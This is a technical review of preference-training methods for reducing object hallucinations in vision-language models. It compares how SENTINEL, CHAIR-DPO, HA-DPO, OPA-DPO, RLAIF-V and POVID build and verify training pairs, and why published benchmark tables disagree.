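### Checking each sentence before the next

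Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, check captions while the model is still writing them. They had found that removing hallucinated objects from the second sentence of a caption made hallucinations in later sentences less likely. It also made the model more likely to mention objects that really were in the image. Their method, SENTINEL, therefore builds pairs of single sentences:

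1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence, given the image, the prompt and the caption so far.
2. A parser breaks each candidate into simple relations, such as "dog, lying on, couch", and the program extracts the objects.
3. Two object detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, look for each object in the image. Both can search for objects by name instead of using a fixed list.
4. An object is factual if both detectors find it and hallucinated if neither does. If they disagree, it is uncertain and the program ignores it.
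5. The program pairs a sentence that has only factual objects (chosen) with one that has a hallucinated object (rejected).
6. The program adds the chosen sentence to the caption and returns to the first step, until the model ends the caption.

Suppose the caption so far is "A dog is sleeping on a grey couch." One candidate for the next sentence mentions a remote beside the dog, and both detectors find the remote. Another mentions a television opposite the couch, and neither detector finds one. These two sentences form a pair. If a third candidate mentions a blanket that only one detector finds, the program doesn't classify the blanket as real or hallucinated. The sentence about the remote then becomes part of the caption, and the model writes new candidates for the third sentence, so one image can provide several pairs.

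The training loss is DPO with the caption so far, $c$, as part of the input:

$$s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m,c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m,c)}$$

Here $y$ is a single sentence, and the loss doesn't train the model to write $c$. Two sentences also have far fewer harmless differences in wording than two whole captions, so more of the update concerns the false object.

Peng and colleagues also require the chosen sentence to mention at least one object that is already in the caption. This rule made little difference to the response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which was 4.3 percent with the rule and 4.6 percent when every chosen sentence was about new objects only. Favouring sentences about objects already mentioned might discourage the model from naming new ones.

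The choice of sentence to add to the caption mattered more. Besides verified sentences, Peng and colleagues tried adding the model's unchecked default continuation and deliberately adding a hallucinated sentence. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent.

| Sentence added to the caption | Object HalBench response-level | Object HalBench mention-level | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
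| No training | 52.7 | 27.9 | 8.4 | 35.5 |
| Verified | 4.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 14.6 |
| Unchecked | 8.6 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 15.6 |
| Hallucinated | 14.3 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 18.6 |

Object HalBench has 300 images, so the response-level rates mean that about 13, 26 and 43 captions contained a hallucination. The order is the same on all four measures, although the differences on AMBER are small. A likely explanation for the order is that a model that has learned to avoid the first error will usually be continuing a true caption, and pairs with verified sentences prepare it for this. But even training with hallucinated sentences in the caption removed almost three-quarters of the original response-level rate, so most of the benefit must come from other parts of the method.

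Using two detectors also led to fewer hallucinations than using either one alone. Neither detector checks colours or numbers, so a sentence that gets one wrong can still become a chosen response. Training on object errors did have some wider benefit, as F1 improved for all six types of hallucination covered by AMBER's yes/no questions.

### Cheaper verifiers

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) presents CHAIR-DPO, in which the model writes two answers to a prompt from LLaVA's training data. A single detector, DETR, lists the objects in the image, and a script treats that list as complete when it computes an existing metric, CHAIRi, for each answer. The answer with the lower score becomes the chosen response. Discarding pairs with equal scores left about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In one comparison,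 keeping the ties and labeling them at random raised AMBER's Hal score from 18.4 to 22.8 percent.

The list contains only COCO's 80 object types. A caption that adds an imaginary lamp and rug to the photograph of the dog would get a perfect score, since neither is a COCO type. If the detector misses the book in the background, a caption that correctly mentions the book gets a worse score than one that leaves it out.

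Repeating the names of objects that are present also lowers CHAIRi. Lee found that 57 to 65 percent of object mentions in COCO captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B and four models trained from it repeated a type of object the caption had already named. CHAIR-DPO trains the model on nearly the same measure that the COCO test uses, so its results on COCO images are less informative than its results on AMBER.

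CSR has the model score its own responses and calibrates the scores with CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches an image. CLIP doesn't need a list of object types. But its similarity score doesn't identify which statement is false, and a caption with one wrong detail may still score high.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, trained a classifier to check responses for hallucinations. They adapted Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, using 8,400 responses that the language model DeepSeek-V3 had labelled. The classifier receives the image, the question, a correct answer and the model's response, and estimates the probability that the response contains any hallucination. Including the correct answer makes the task easier, but the method only works for questions that already have one.

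For each prompt, the model being trained writes five responses. The chosen response is the one with the lowest probability of hallucination, and the rejected response is the one with the highest. Their probabilities must also fall on opposite sides of 0.5, so the program drops any prompt for which all five responses seem correct or all five seem hallucinated.

### Errors that both captions share

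This last rule addresses the weakness Yang and colleagues point out in sampled pairs, that both responses may contain hallucinations. Training on such a pair may encourage an error. In the earlier example, caption A has one false claim, the television, and caption B has two. If B doesn't mention a television, training the model to prefer A makes it more likely to mention one.

Models seem to repeat their errors often. Yu, Xu and colleagues report that keeping the prompts with five matching labels nearly doubled the training data, so almost half of the prompts must have had matching labels. If each response had an independent 50 percent chance of containing a hallucination, all five labels would match for only one prompt in 16. Some of these prompts were probably easy questions that the model always answered correctly. For the others, taking a few more samples may not produce a correct response.

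Training on the additional prompts made the results worse. The share of Object HalBench captions with a hallucination rose from 13.7 to 19.0 percent, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 34 to 65 percent. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B had a rate of 61 percent on MMHal-Bench, so on that benchmark the extra pairs appear to have cancelled out the benefit of training.

But dropping these prompts means that the model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong, which may be the ones where it most needs to improve. SENTINEL has a similar limit, because it can build a pair only if at least one candidate sentence passes the detectors. An outside editor can supply a correct response even when the model never writes one.

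### Corrected pairs

In corrected pairs, the outside editor may be a person, as in RLHF-V, or another model. For HSA-DPO, according to Yu, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-4V first marked the hallucinations in 6,000 image descriptions. A 40B detector was trained on these marks, and a 34B model rewrote the sentences that contained hallucinations. HA-DPO uses GPT-4 to find and correct errors. In all three, the rejected response is on-policy only if it comes from the model being trained, or from one that produces similar outputs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that the released RLHF-V dataset contains no responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The dataset's largest sources are the Muffin model (39 percent) and the original LLaVA (29 percent).

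Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced HA-DPO in *Beyond Hallucinations*. They had the model describe 2,000 images from Visual Genome. GPT-4 then compared each description with the dataset's notes about regions of the image and corrected the sentences it judged to be hallucinated. The errors therefore come from the model, as Yang and colleagues say, and Lee's phrase "inserted hallucinations" is wrong for these descriptions.

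GPT-4 then rewrote both the original and the corrected description in three ways, so the final wording is not the model's. It also turned the descriptions into questions with right and wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues did this because correction alone would give the two responses different styles, and DPO could learn to prefer GPT-4's style instead of the truth. Without the rewriting, one model they trained, MiniGPT-4, began to repeat itself. The share of distinct words in its descriptions fell from 60 to 18 percent, but only to 57 percent when both responses were in GPT-4's style. However, the rewriting makes the rejected response less on-policy, and Peng and colleagues got slightly worse results when GPT-4 reworded SENTINEL's pairs.

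### When the verifier is wrong

HA-DPO also includes an example of a verifier relying on incomplete notes. The model described people skiing, with trees in the background and a blue sky with some clouds. GPT-4 marked the trees and the sky as hallucinations because the notes did not mention them. It also rejected the statement that snow covered the slope, although its own correction placed the skiers on "a snowy hill". The corrected description leaves out the trees and the sky. If they were in the photograph, this pair trains the model to omit visible objects.

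Zhao and colleagues measured how often this kind of judgement is wrong, using about 250 sentences from their evaluation. With the dataset's notes alone, GPT-4 judged 88.3 percent of the sentences correctly, and 11 percent of those it marked as hallucinated were correct. When people added missing facts to the notes, its accuracy rose to 95.8 percent. They added these facts only for the evaluation images, so 88.3 percent is probably the better guide to accuracy on the training pairs.

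Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, checked 8,386 pairs from the released HSA-DPO dataset by giving each pair and its image to Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini. They told each model to approve a pair if the chosen response was clearly more accurate, kept the essential correct content and added no important hallucination. One approval was enough to keep the pair. If neither model approved, LLaVA-1.5-7B tried to repair the chosen response, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the result. Alqahtani et al. ran this process once with instructions alone and once with two worked examples added, one approval and one rejection.

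| | Instructions only | With two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs approved | 7,818 (93.2%) | 7,132 (85.0%) |
| Pairs rejected | 568 | 1,254 |
| Repairs judged | 473 | 1,063 |
| Repairs approved | 244 (51.6%) | 746 (70.2%) |

Two short examples more than doubled the number of rejected pairs, so neither approval rate is a reliable estimate of how many pairs are good. Requiring both models to approve could only have lowered the rates. No human checked the pairs either, so some may have been wrongly rejected or approved.

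Cleaning the data had little visible effect on training. LLaVA-1.5-7B had a CHAIRs of 53.0 percent on Object HalBench before training and 37.7 percent after ordinary DPO on all the released pairs. With the judged and repaired pairs, it scored 36.0 percent in the version with instructions only and 40.3 percent in the version with examples. On 300 images, that is five fewer and eight more hallucinated captions than with ordinary DPO. Alqahtani and colleagues ran each version once and also changed the loss for the judged pairs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of cleaning.

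The result contrasts with the RLAIF-V experiment, in which a verifier with 90.0 percent agreement led to a much higher hallucination rate than one with 96.7 percent. The type of mistake may matter as much as the number of mistakes, because scattered mislabelled pairs partly cancel out, while a verifier that repeatedly accepts the same false object trains the model to keep mentioning it.

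## The theoretical case for training on a model's own errors

Sampled pairs need a verifier and far more compute than injected pairs, so they are worth using only if a model learns more from its own text. Yang and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, they argue that DPO can't teach a model to write a chosen response that the reference model would almost never produce. Second, an injected error in the rejected response isn't the model's own, so making it less likely leaves the model's real errors in place.

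These claims apply to different data. The claim about chosen responses matters most for corrected pairs, because an outside editor has changed the chosen text. It doesn't apply to POVID, whose chosen answers come from LLaVA's own training data, because Yang and colleagues count a reference answer as on-policy if the model was fine-tuned on it. Their case against POVID therefore depends only on the rejected responses.

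### Unlikely chosen responses

The DPO loss comes from an older objective, which rewards good responses and penalises the model for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,m)$ approaches zero while $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,m)$ does not, the divergence grows without limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model trained towards this objective cannot learn a chosen response whose reference probability is near zero.

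That would be true of a probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives every token, and so every response, some probability. The penalty can be large but is always finite. Suppose that the reference model gives a response a probability of $e^{-60}$, and that training raises it to 0.1 and scales all other responses down in proportion. The divergence is then

$$0.1\,\log\frac{0.1}{e^{-60}}+0.9\,\log 0.9\approx 5.7\ \text{nats}$$

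A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and a fall of one nat in log-probability divides the probability by about 2.7. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Yang and colleagues use, the penalty is 0.57.

Whether that is too much depends on the reward. The optimal solution to the objective multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. It gives this response a probability of 0.1 if its reward is about 5.8 higher than that of the alternatives. DPO assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another is the logistic function of their difference in reward, so a judge would prefer this response 99.7 percent of the time. That is demanding, but a correct caption could achieve it against captions with obvious errors.

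A probability of $e^{-60}$ is also ordinary. In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model generate its own preference pairs, and the chosen responses had an average perplexity of 1.76, or about 0.57 nats per token. At that perplexity, a 100-token response has a probability of around $e^{-57}$, so any rule that excluded responses near $e^{-60}$ would also exclude much of the model's own text. For a corrected caption, the probability of the edited words is a more useful measure. Raising the probability of one correct word from 0.01 to 0.6 adds about 2.1 nats of divergence at that word.

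Yu, Xu and colleagues restate the argument without an infinite penalty. They note that the best solution only reweights the reference model's probabilities, so if the reward has an upper limit, a sufficiently unlikely response stays unlikely. For example, if rewards differ by at most 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the largest possible factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which would raise a probability of $e^{-60}$ to only about $e^{-50}$. This follows if the reward is limited, but the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses and doesn't set such a limit.

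Their experiment partly supports the claim. They took a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B already trained with one round of DPO and gave it a second round in two ways. The model generated the rejected responses in both, while the chosen responses came from the model in one and from the dataset's reference answers in the other.

| | Object HalBench CHAIRs | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 48.7% | 50% |
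| Model's own chosen responses | 13.7% | 34% |
| Reference answers as chosen responses | 24.3% | 48% |

The model's own text was clearly better, but training with reference answers still halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench. The rejected responses may account for much of that improvement. The reference answers also differ from the model's text in style, so part of their disadvantage may come from DPO learning the style.

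### The shrinking weight on each pair

Yang and colleagues also explain the problem through the weight that DPO gives to each update, which is

$$w=\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

They argue that one training step on an off-policy chosen response makes $s(y_w)$ so large that the weight drops towards zero, even though the response is still too unlikely for the model to generate.

But the weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, however unlikely its responses are, so the signal can only weaken later, as the margin grows. This is possible in principle, because the weight depends on how much a response's probability has changed, not on how large it is. If training raises the chosen response's probability from $e^{-60}$ to $e^{-30}$ and leaves the rejected one's unchanged, the weight falls to 0.047, but the model would still practically never write the chosen response.

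Zhang and colleagues make a stronger version of this claim. They let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m)$ go to zero in the denominator of $s(y_w)$, which sends $s(y_w)$ to infinity and the weight to zero. They overlook the numerator, which starts out equal to the denominator. The ratio can become large only if the model has already made the response much more likely, which off-policy text supposedly prevents.

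Zhang and colleagues support the claim by scoring how well different pairs match the base model. RLHF-V pairs averaged −58.5, and 68 percent of their scores were negative. One of the two kinds of pair generated by their own method averaged 12.4, with 8.5 percent negative. They interpret a large negative score as a sign that DPO will have difficulty learning from a pair. Such a score apparently means that the base model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. If so, the model also has the most to learn from these pairs, since a model that already favours the correct caption has less to change.

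### Revised responses before and after training

Yang and colleagues tested their theory on 200 responses that GPT-4V had substantially revised. They calculated each revised response's average log-probability per token under different models. Plain DPO left the distribution of these averages almost unchanged, while their own method, OPA-DPO, shifted it considerably higher.

OPA-DPO begins with supervised fine-tuning on reference answers and GPT-4V's revisions of the model's responses, which directly raises the probability of both. The fine-tuned model then becomes both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, so the revisions are on-policy by the time DPO begins. The table shows the average divergence per token between the models on the 200 responses, in nats.

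| Models compared | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO and the original model | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Fine-tuned model and the original model | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| OPA-DPO and the fine-tuned model | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| OPA-DPO and the original model | 0.371 | 0.261 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that plain DPO can't move a model far enough to reach the revised text, and it did not do so here. For the 7B model, the largest per-token divergence in a response averaged 0.40 nats after plain DPO and 2.29 nats after OPA-DPO. Only the second is large enough for a correction like the one above, which raised a word's probability from 0.01 to 0.6.

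But the table doesn't show that off-policy text was the obstacle. If it had been, DPO should have moved the model further once the text was on-policy, but it moved the model slightly less, by 0.025 nats instead of 0.039. Most of the movement came from the fine-tuning stage, which had no divergence penalty and a learning rate 20 times as high ($2\times10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-6}$). A run of plain DPO at a higher learning rate would help separate these explanations.

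The unchanged log-probabilities also fit badly with the vanishing-weight theory. A rise of 30 nats in a 100-token response is 0.3 nats per token, which should have been visible. If the chosen responses hardly gained any probability, their gains can't have made the weight vanish.

DPO often fails to raise the probability of chosen responses for reasons other than divergence. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that theory and experiments both show a DPO update often makes the chosen response less likely along with the rejected one. Yang and colleagues observed the same decline and added a term to OPA-DPO's loss to counter it. Their extra fine-tuning reduced hallucinations in a separate ablation, so it may be good practice even if the divergence argument doesn't explain why it works.

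### Injected errors and the errors they leave behind

The claim about rejected responses doesn't depend on any divergence. Suppose a caption of the dog photograph has reached the words "next to the". The model might hallucinate "television" next, while an editor has injected "umbrella". The table uses invented numbers, with $\beta=0.1$ and no change in the chosen response.

| | Injected error ("umbrella") | Model's own error ("television") |
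|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | $e^{-12}$, or 6 in a million | $e^{-1}$, or 37% |
| Fall during training | 30 nats | 5 nats |
| Probability after training | $e^{-42}$ | $e^{-6}$, or 0.25% |
| DPO weight after training | 0.047 | 0.378 |

Training on the injected pair uses most of its signal to suppress a word that almost never appeared. If nothing else changes, the television is as likely as before. With the sampled pair, a much smaller fall in log-probability makes a common error rare, and most of the signal remains. This difference depends on how unlikely the injected error is, so methods that inject plausible errors have an advantage.

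The example also leaves out the chosen response, and training on it can make the model's own error less likely. A model gives each possible next word a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the two responses are identical up to the object's name, a DPO step acting directly on these scores raises the chosen word's score, lowers the rejected word's by the same amount and leaves the others alone. Suppose the chosen word is "remote", with a probability of 20 percent. Raising its score by 1 takes it to 40 percent and reduces "television" from 37 to 27 percent, although neither response mentions a television. An injected pair can therefore correct a real error if the chosen caption names an object that is in the image at the point where the model would hallucinate.

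If the responses differ before that point, for example because the editor also changed the couch's colour, the result may be the opposite. Lowering the score of "umbrella" now raises every other word's score in proportion to its probability. If a step lowers the score of "umbrella" by 1 and the remaining probability is spread over many unlikely words, "television" rises from 37 to 44 percent. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* calls this the squeezing effect, in which DPO moves probability from other responses to the one that is already the most likely.

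*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the effect in vision-language models to "easy negatives", which are rejected responses that the model can already distinguish from the chosen ones. DPO gives these pairs less weight, but often not little enough to suppress their influence. If this is right, training on an implausible injected error could harm the model as well as waste training.

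Yu, Xu and colleagues offer a related proof. They consider a position where the model's most likely word is a hallucination and show that an off-policy training step doesn't reduce that word's lead over a correct word. They conclude that the hallucination remains the most likely word. However, the proof excludes the word in the training example. If that word is the correct one, as "remote" was above, it may still overtake the hallucination.

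### Learning to rely on the image

A model uses the same parameters to write about umbrellas and televisions, so training on one could affect the other. The model has to rely more on the image to tell a plausible injected error, such as POVID's fishing poles, from the truth, and this could also make it less likely to mention other objects that aren't there. APASI's results are consistent with this, since even injecting random absent objects helped somewhat.

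Research on text-only models offers some indirect support. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of the chosen and rejected responses in DPO. Learning from rejected responses had no clear effect on how the model moved towards targets similar to its training data, but later in training it did affect how the model moved towards targets unlike that data. This may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. The experiments did not involve images or injected errors.

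Zhang and colleagues expect edited and injected text to teach a model little about using images. When two responses differ by only a few words, their effects on the parameters that process the image nearly cancel out, so the update is small. To avoid this, their method has the model write the chosen response with an enlarged view of the relevant part of the image, and the rejected response with that part obscured. A second kind of pair uses an image with added noise for the rejected response.

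But a small update can still be useful, because what remains concerns the words that differ, and the model needs the image to decide those words. Zhang and colleagues also assume, without proof, that text that depends more on the image produces larger updates to these parameters.

TextVQA is a set of questions about writing in photographs, with boxes marking the location of each answer. On these questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average attention inside the box was 14.7 times that outside it. The ratio rose to 15.6 after DPO on the corrected pairs from RLHF-V, and to 18.7 after P²-DPO. The text edits in the RLHF-V pairs slightly increased the model's focus on the right place, but accuracy on questions with a high ratio fell from 66.3 to 65.7 percent. P²-DPO raised it to 70.1 percent.

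The ratios for the original model and P²-DPO match the paper's figures for layer 14 alone, one of the model's 32 layers. Averaged over all layers, P²-DPO raised the ratio only from 5.54 to 5.64. The attention test did not include a model trained on injected pairs, so it can't show whether such pairs teach a model to rely on the image.

### When outside text works better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) challenge the general preference for on-policy text in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, using experiments on text-only chat models. They trained each model for two rounds of DPO. In each round, the responses came either from other models, through the UltraFeedback dataset, or from the model itself at the start of the round. The same small preference model, PairRM, ranked both kinds. The table shows the length-adjusted percentage of comparisons in which a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained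 model's answers to GPT-4's.

| Source of the responses | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models, then other models | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then other models | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

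Llama-3 always gained more from its own responses. Zephyr did best when it started with outside text and then switched to its own. Phi-2 always gained more from outside text, and Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B followed the same pattern.

Sun, Li and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. In the "preference injection" stage (the term is unrelated to injected errors), a model rarely produces good answers and needs varied examples to learn what people prefer. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already produce good answers and benefits more from high-quality examples.

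To separate the effect of the text's origin from that of its other properties, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were off-policy but better than the UltraFeedback responses and less varied within each pair. In a first round, the Llama-3 responses added 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own text (5.6) and far less than UltraFeedback (12.7). After a first round on UltraFeedback, they added 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own text and 3.0 for more UltraFeedback. Origin alone therefore doesn't determine how useful a response is. The four-point lead of Zephyr's own text over Llama-3's could be a benefit of on-policy data, but it disappears when the scores aren't adjusted for length.

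They also propose a test for choosing between the two sources. PairRM compares the model's responses with the outside responses on 2,000 prompts, and the winning source supplies the data for the next round of training. The test predicted the better choice in 14 of 15 cases across the five models. In the exception, Zephyr's own responses won 58 percent of the comparisons, but training on UltraFeedback improved the model more.

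These results weaken the claim that on-policy text is always better, but they don't show that injected hallucinations work. Both responses in an UltraFeedback pair are ordinary answers from other models, and the judge scored general quality, not factual accuracy. Sun, Li and colleagues also used a $\beta$ of 0.01, a tenth of the value in OPA-DPO. At that setting, a pair with a margin of 30 nats keeps a weight of 0.43 instead of 0.047, and the penalty for leaving the reference model is a tenth as large. Both effects make it easier for the model to learn from outside text.

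Like Zephyr, LLaVA-1.5 has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, so it might also benefit from training on outside text first. Yu, Xu and colleagues follow this order, using reference answers as the chosen responses in the first round and the model's own responses in the second. The first round lowered CHAIRs only from 55.0 to 48.7 percent, and they included it mainly to make the responses longer. RLAIF-V greatly reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 using the model's own captions from the start. LLaVA's captions may already be good enough to serve as chosen responses, whereas Phi-2's answers lost about three-quarters of their comparisons with outside text.

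## What published benchmark tables show

Yang and colleagues also support their case with benchmark scores. In their comparison, RLAIF-V, the only method that relies entirely on sampled pairs, clearly beats earlier methods that use injected or corrected pairs. They describe the other differences between the methods as minor. Tables in other papers also show fewer hallucinations after training with RLAIF-V than with POVID. But the reported benefit of POVID varies widely across those tables, and the other differences between the methods are large enough to explain much of the ranking.

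### Scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B

The table gives the main results from Yang and colleagues, in percent. They re-tested models whose developers had released the weights and copied HALVA's scores from its paper. The POPE column gives scores on the adversarial version.

| Method | Kind of pair | Origin of scores | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER HalRate | Object HalBench CHAIRs | Object HalBench CHAIRi | POPE accuracy |
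|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | Re-tested | 7.7 | 34.7 | 55.7 | 16.0 | 84.9 |
| POVID | Injected | Re-tested | 7.4 | 34.3 | 50.7 | 15.3 | 84.8 |
| HALVA | Injected | Copied | 6.6 | 32.2 | 41.4 | 11.7 | |
| HA-DPO | Corrected | Re-tested | 7.8 | 35.6 | 54.0 | 14.5 | 84.9 |
| RLAIF-V | Sampled | Re-tested | 3.0 | 16.2 | 16.0 | 3.7 | 81.6 |
| OPA-DPO | Corrected | Authors' own method | 2.2 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 4.3 | 82.6 |

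On AMBER's 1,004 images, the POVID model hallucinated in about four fewer captions than the model without preference training, and the HA-DPO model hallucinated in about nine more. RLAIF-V reduced the number of captions with hallucinations from 348 to 163, and OPA-DPO reduced it to 116.

The table probably understates HALVA's improvement. In the HALVA paper, the model's CHAIR and coverage before HALVA training match AMBER's published scores, which include a HalRate of 36.4. From that baseline, HALVA improves HalRate by 4.2 points instead of 2.5.

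OPA-DPO's lead over RLAIF-V is less certain than the lead both have over the rest. On Object HalBench, OPA-DPO hallucinated in 39 of 300 captions and RLAIF-V in 48, a difference that could easily be chance. On MMHal-Bench, RLAIF-V does better, with a hallucination rate of 38 percent against 45 percent for OPA-DPO.

Yang and colleagues drew OPA-DPO's 4,800 training examples from the RLAIF-V dataset and used its chosen responses as the reference answers. OPA-DPO's score therefore partly reflects RLAIF-V's sampling and verification. No method in the table that builds its pairs only by correcting responses comes close to RLAIF-V.

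### The same methods in other papers

The SENTINEL and APASI papers also compare methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The next table shows their scores, in percent, beside those from the OPA-DPO paper.

| Measure and method | Yang and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AMBER CHAIR** | | | |
| No preference training | 7.7 | 8.4 | 7.8 |
| POVID | 7.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| HA-DPO | 7.8 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
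| RLAIF-V | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| **Object HalBench, share of captions** | | | |
| No preference training | 55.7 | 52.7 | 51.0 |
| POVID | 50.7 | 33.4 | 33.6 |
| HA-DPO | 54.0 | 37.0 | |
| RLAIF-V | 16.0 | 7.8 | 20.8 |
| **Object HalBench, share of mentions** | | | |
| No preference training | 16.0 | 28.0 | 13.7 |
| POVID | 15.3 | 16.6 | 9.0 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.7 | 4.2 | 6.0 |

In the POVID paper, Zhou and colleagues report that CHAIRs fell from 66.8 to 31.8 percent, a drop of 52 percent. The corresponding drops in three later papers are 9, 37 and 34 percent. POVID has almost no effect on AMBER CHAIR in one of them, the OPA-DPO paper, but lowers it by about a third in the other two. Depending on the table, a reader could conclude that POVID halves the number of hallucinated captions or does very little.

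RLAIF-V's AMBER scores are almost the same in every table. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench varies from 7.8 to 20.8 percent between tables, but it is well below POVID's in each one.

### Why the tables disagree

AMBER comes with its own images and scoring code, and the untrained model's three scores differ by at most 0.7 points, while POVID's differ by 2.2. A different prompt or length limit would probably have changed both models' scores. More likely, the papers tested different POVID weights, or some of the figures are copies.

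Yang and colleagues tested the weights that POVID's developers released. The other two papers don't explain where their AMBER scores for POVID came from. The scores can't be from the POVID paper, which has no AMBER results. But Lu and colleagues give POVID the same scores as the POVID paper on POPE and three tests of general ability, and in their appendix, Peng and colleagues mark its MM-Vet score as copied. If the released weights differ from those in the POVID paper, Yang and colleagues' results may be accurate for the release but still underestimate the method.

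Some separate evidence suggests that POVID's pairs are useful. When Lu and colleagues added all 17,000 of them to the 23,000 pairs they had made with APASI, CHAIRs on Object HalBench fell from 38.1 to 34.9 percent, although some of that improvement may come from having more data.

Test conditions explain more of the disagreement about captions of COCO images. Peng and colleagues use eight prompts, while Zhou and colleagues don't state the prompt, the length limit or the number of images for their CHAIR test. Their untrained model has the highest share of hallucinated captions of the four papers (66.8 percent) but the lowest share of hallucinated mentions (12.7 percent). Longer captions would produce this pattern, since they have more chances to contain an error. Yang and colleagues use 300 images and exclude published results based on only 50.

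The scripts probably count objects differently as well. The untrained model's share of hallucinated mentions is twice as high in the SENTINEL paper as in the APASI paper, although its share of hallucinated captions is nearly the same. Mention-level scores from these two papers are therefore not comparable.

Copied scores may also come from tests with different settings. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) state in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* that they re-evaluated all the preference-training methods they compared. These include mDPO, which adds a comparison between an intact and a damaged image to the DPO loss. But seven of their mDPO scores on LLaVA-1.5 are identical to those that Yang and colleagues had copied from the mDPO paper, so these were probably copied too. In their table, mDPO appears to reduce hallucinated mentions from 26.5 to 9.8 percent. Other papers measured only 14 to 16 percent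 for the untrained model, so much of this gain may come from different evaluation scripts.

Some rows may be wrong. Lu and colleagues list an AMBER CHAIR of 3.7 for HA-DPO and 7.2 for CLIP-DPO, which uses CLIP to rank responses. Peng and colleagues list 6.7 for HA-DPO and 3.7 for CLIP-DPO, which suggests that someone swapped two rows. In an ablation table in the POVID paper, the untrained model has the same four general ability scores as a model trained on VLFeedback has in another table. The untrained model's hallucination scores are correct, but its general ability scores appear to belong to the VLFeedback model.

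### What else differs between the methods

Even a table without such errors compares complete training recipes, which differ in much more than who wrote the false statement.

| Method | Training examples | Chosen text | Labeller or editor | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | 17,000 | Answers from LLaVA's training data | GPT-4V | DPO, then a stage with noised images |
| HALVA | 21,500 | Gemini's captions | Gemini and a co-occurrence list, among others | Phrase-level loss without DPO |
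| HA-DPO | 6,000 | Corrected and reworded descriptions | GPT-4 | DPO with an added language-modelling term |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | The model's own captions | 34B LLaVA-NeXT | Four rounds of DPO |
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | RLAIF-V's chosen responses and GPT-4V's revisions | GPT-4V | Fine-tuning, then a modified DPO loss |

The reported number of examples also differs between papers. Lu and colleagues list 83,000 for RLAIF-V instead of 16,000. The 16,000 figure matches four rounds of 4,000 prompts, and 83,000 may be the size of the released dataset.

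The amount of data can change a method's score as much as the choice of method. When Lu and colleagues increased APASI's training set from 23,000 to 130,000 pairs by adding new images, CHAIRs on Object HalBench fell from 38.1 to 23.2 percent. Peng and colleagues trained SENTINEL on 2,000 and 8,600 sampled pairs and got rates of 39.0 and 4.3 percent. RLHF-V, trained on 1,400 human-corrected pairs, had a rate of 12.2 percent, which is better than SENTINEL's result with 2,000 pairs but worse than its result with 8,600. Cost per pair also matters, since SENTINEL's pairs need no human annotators.

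More data does not guarantee a better result, though. LLaVA-RLHF, which used 122,000 examples and a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, raised the AMBER HalRate from 34.7 to 46.6 percent in Yang and colleagues' test.

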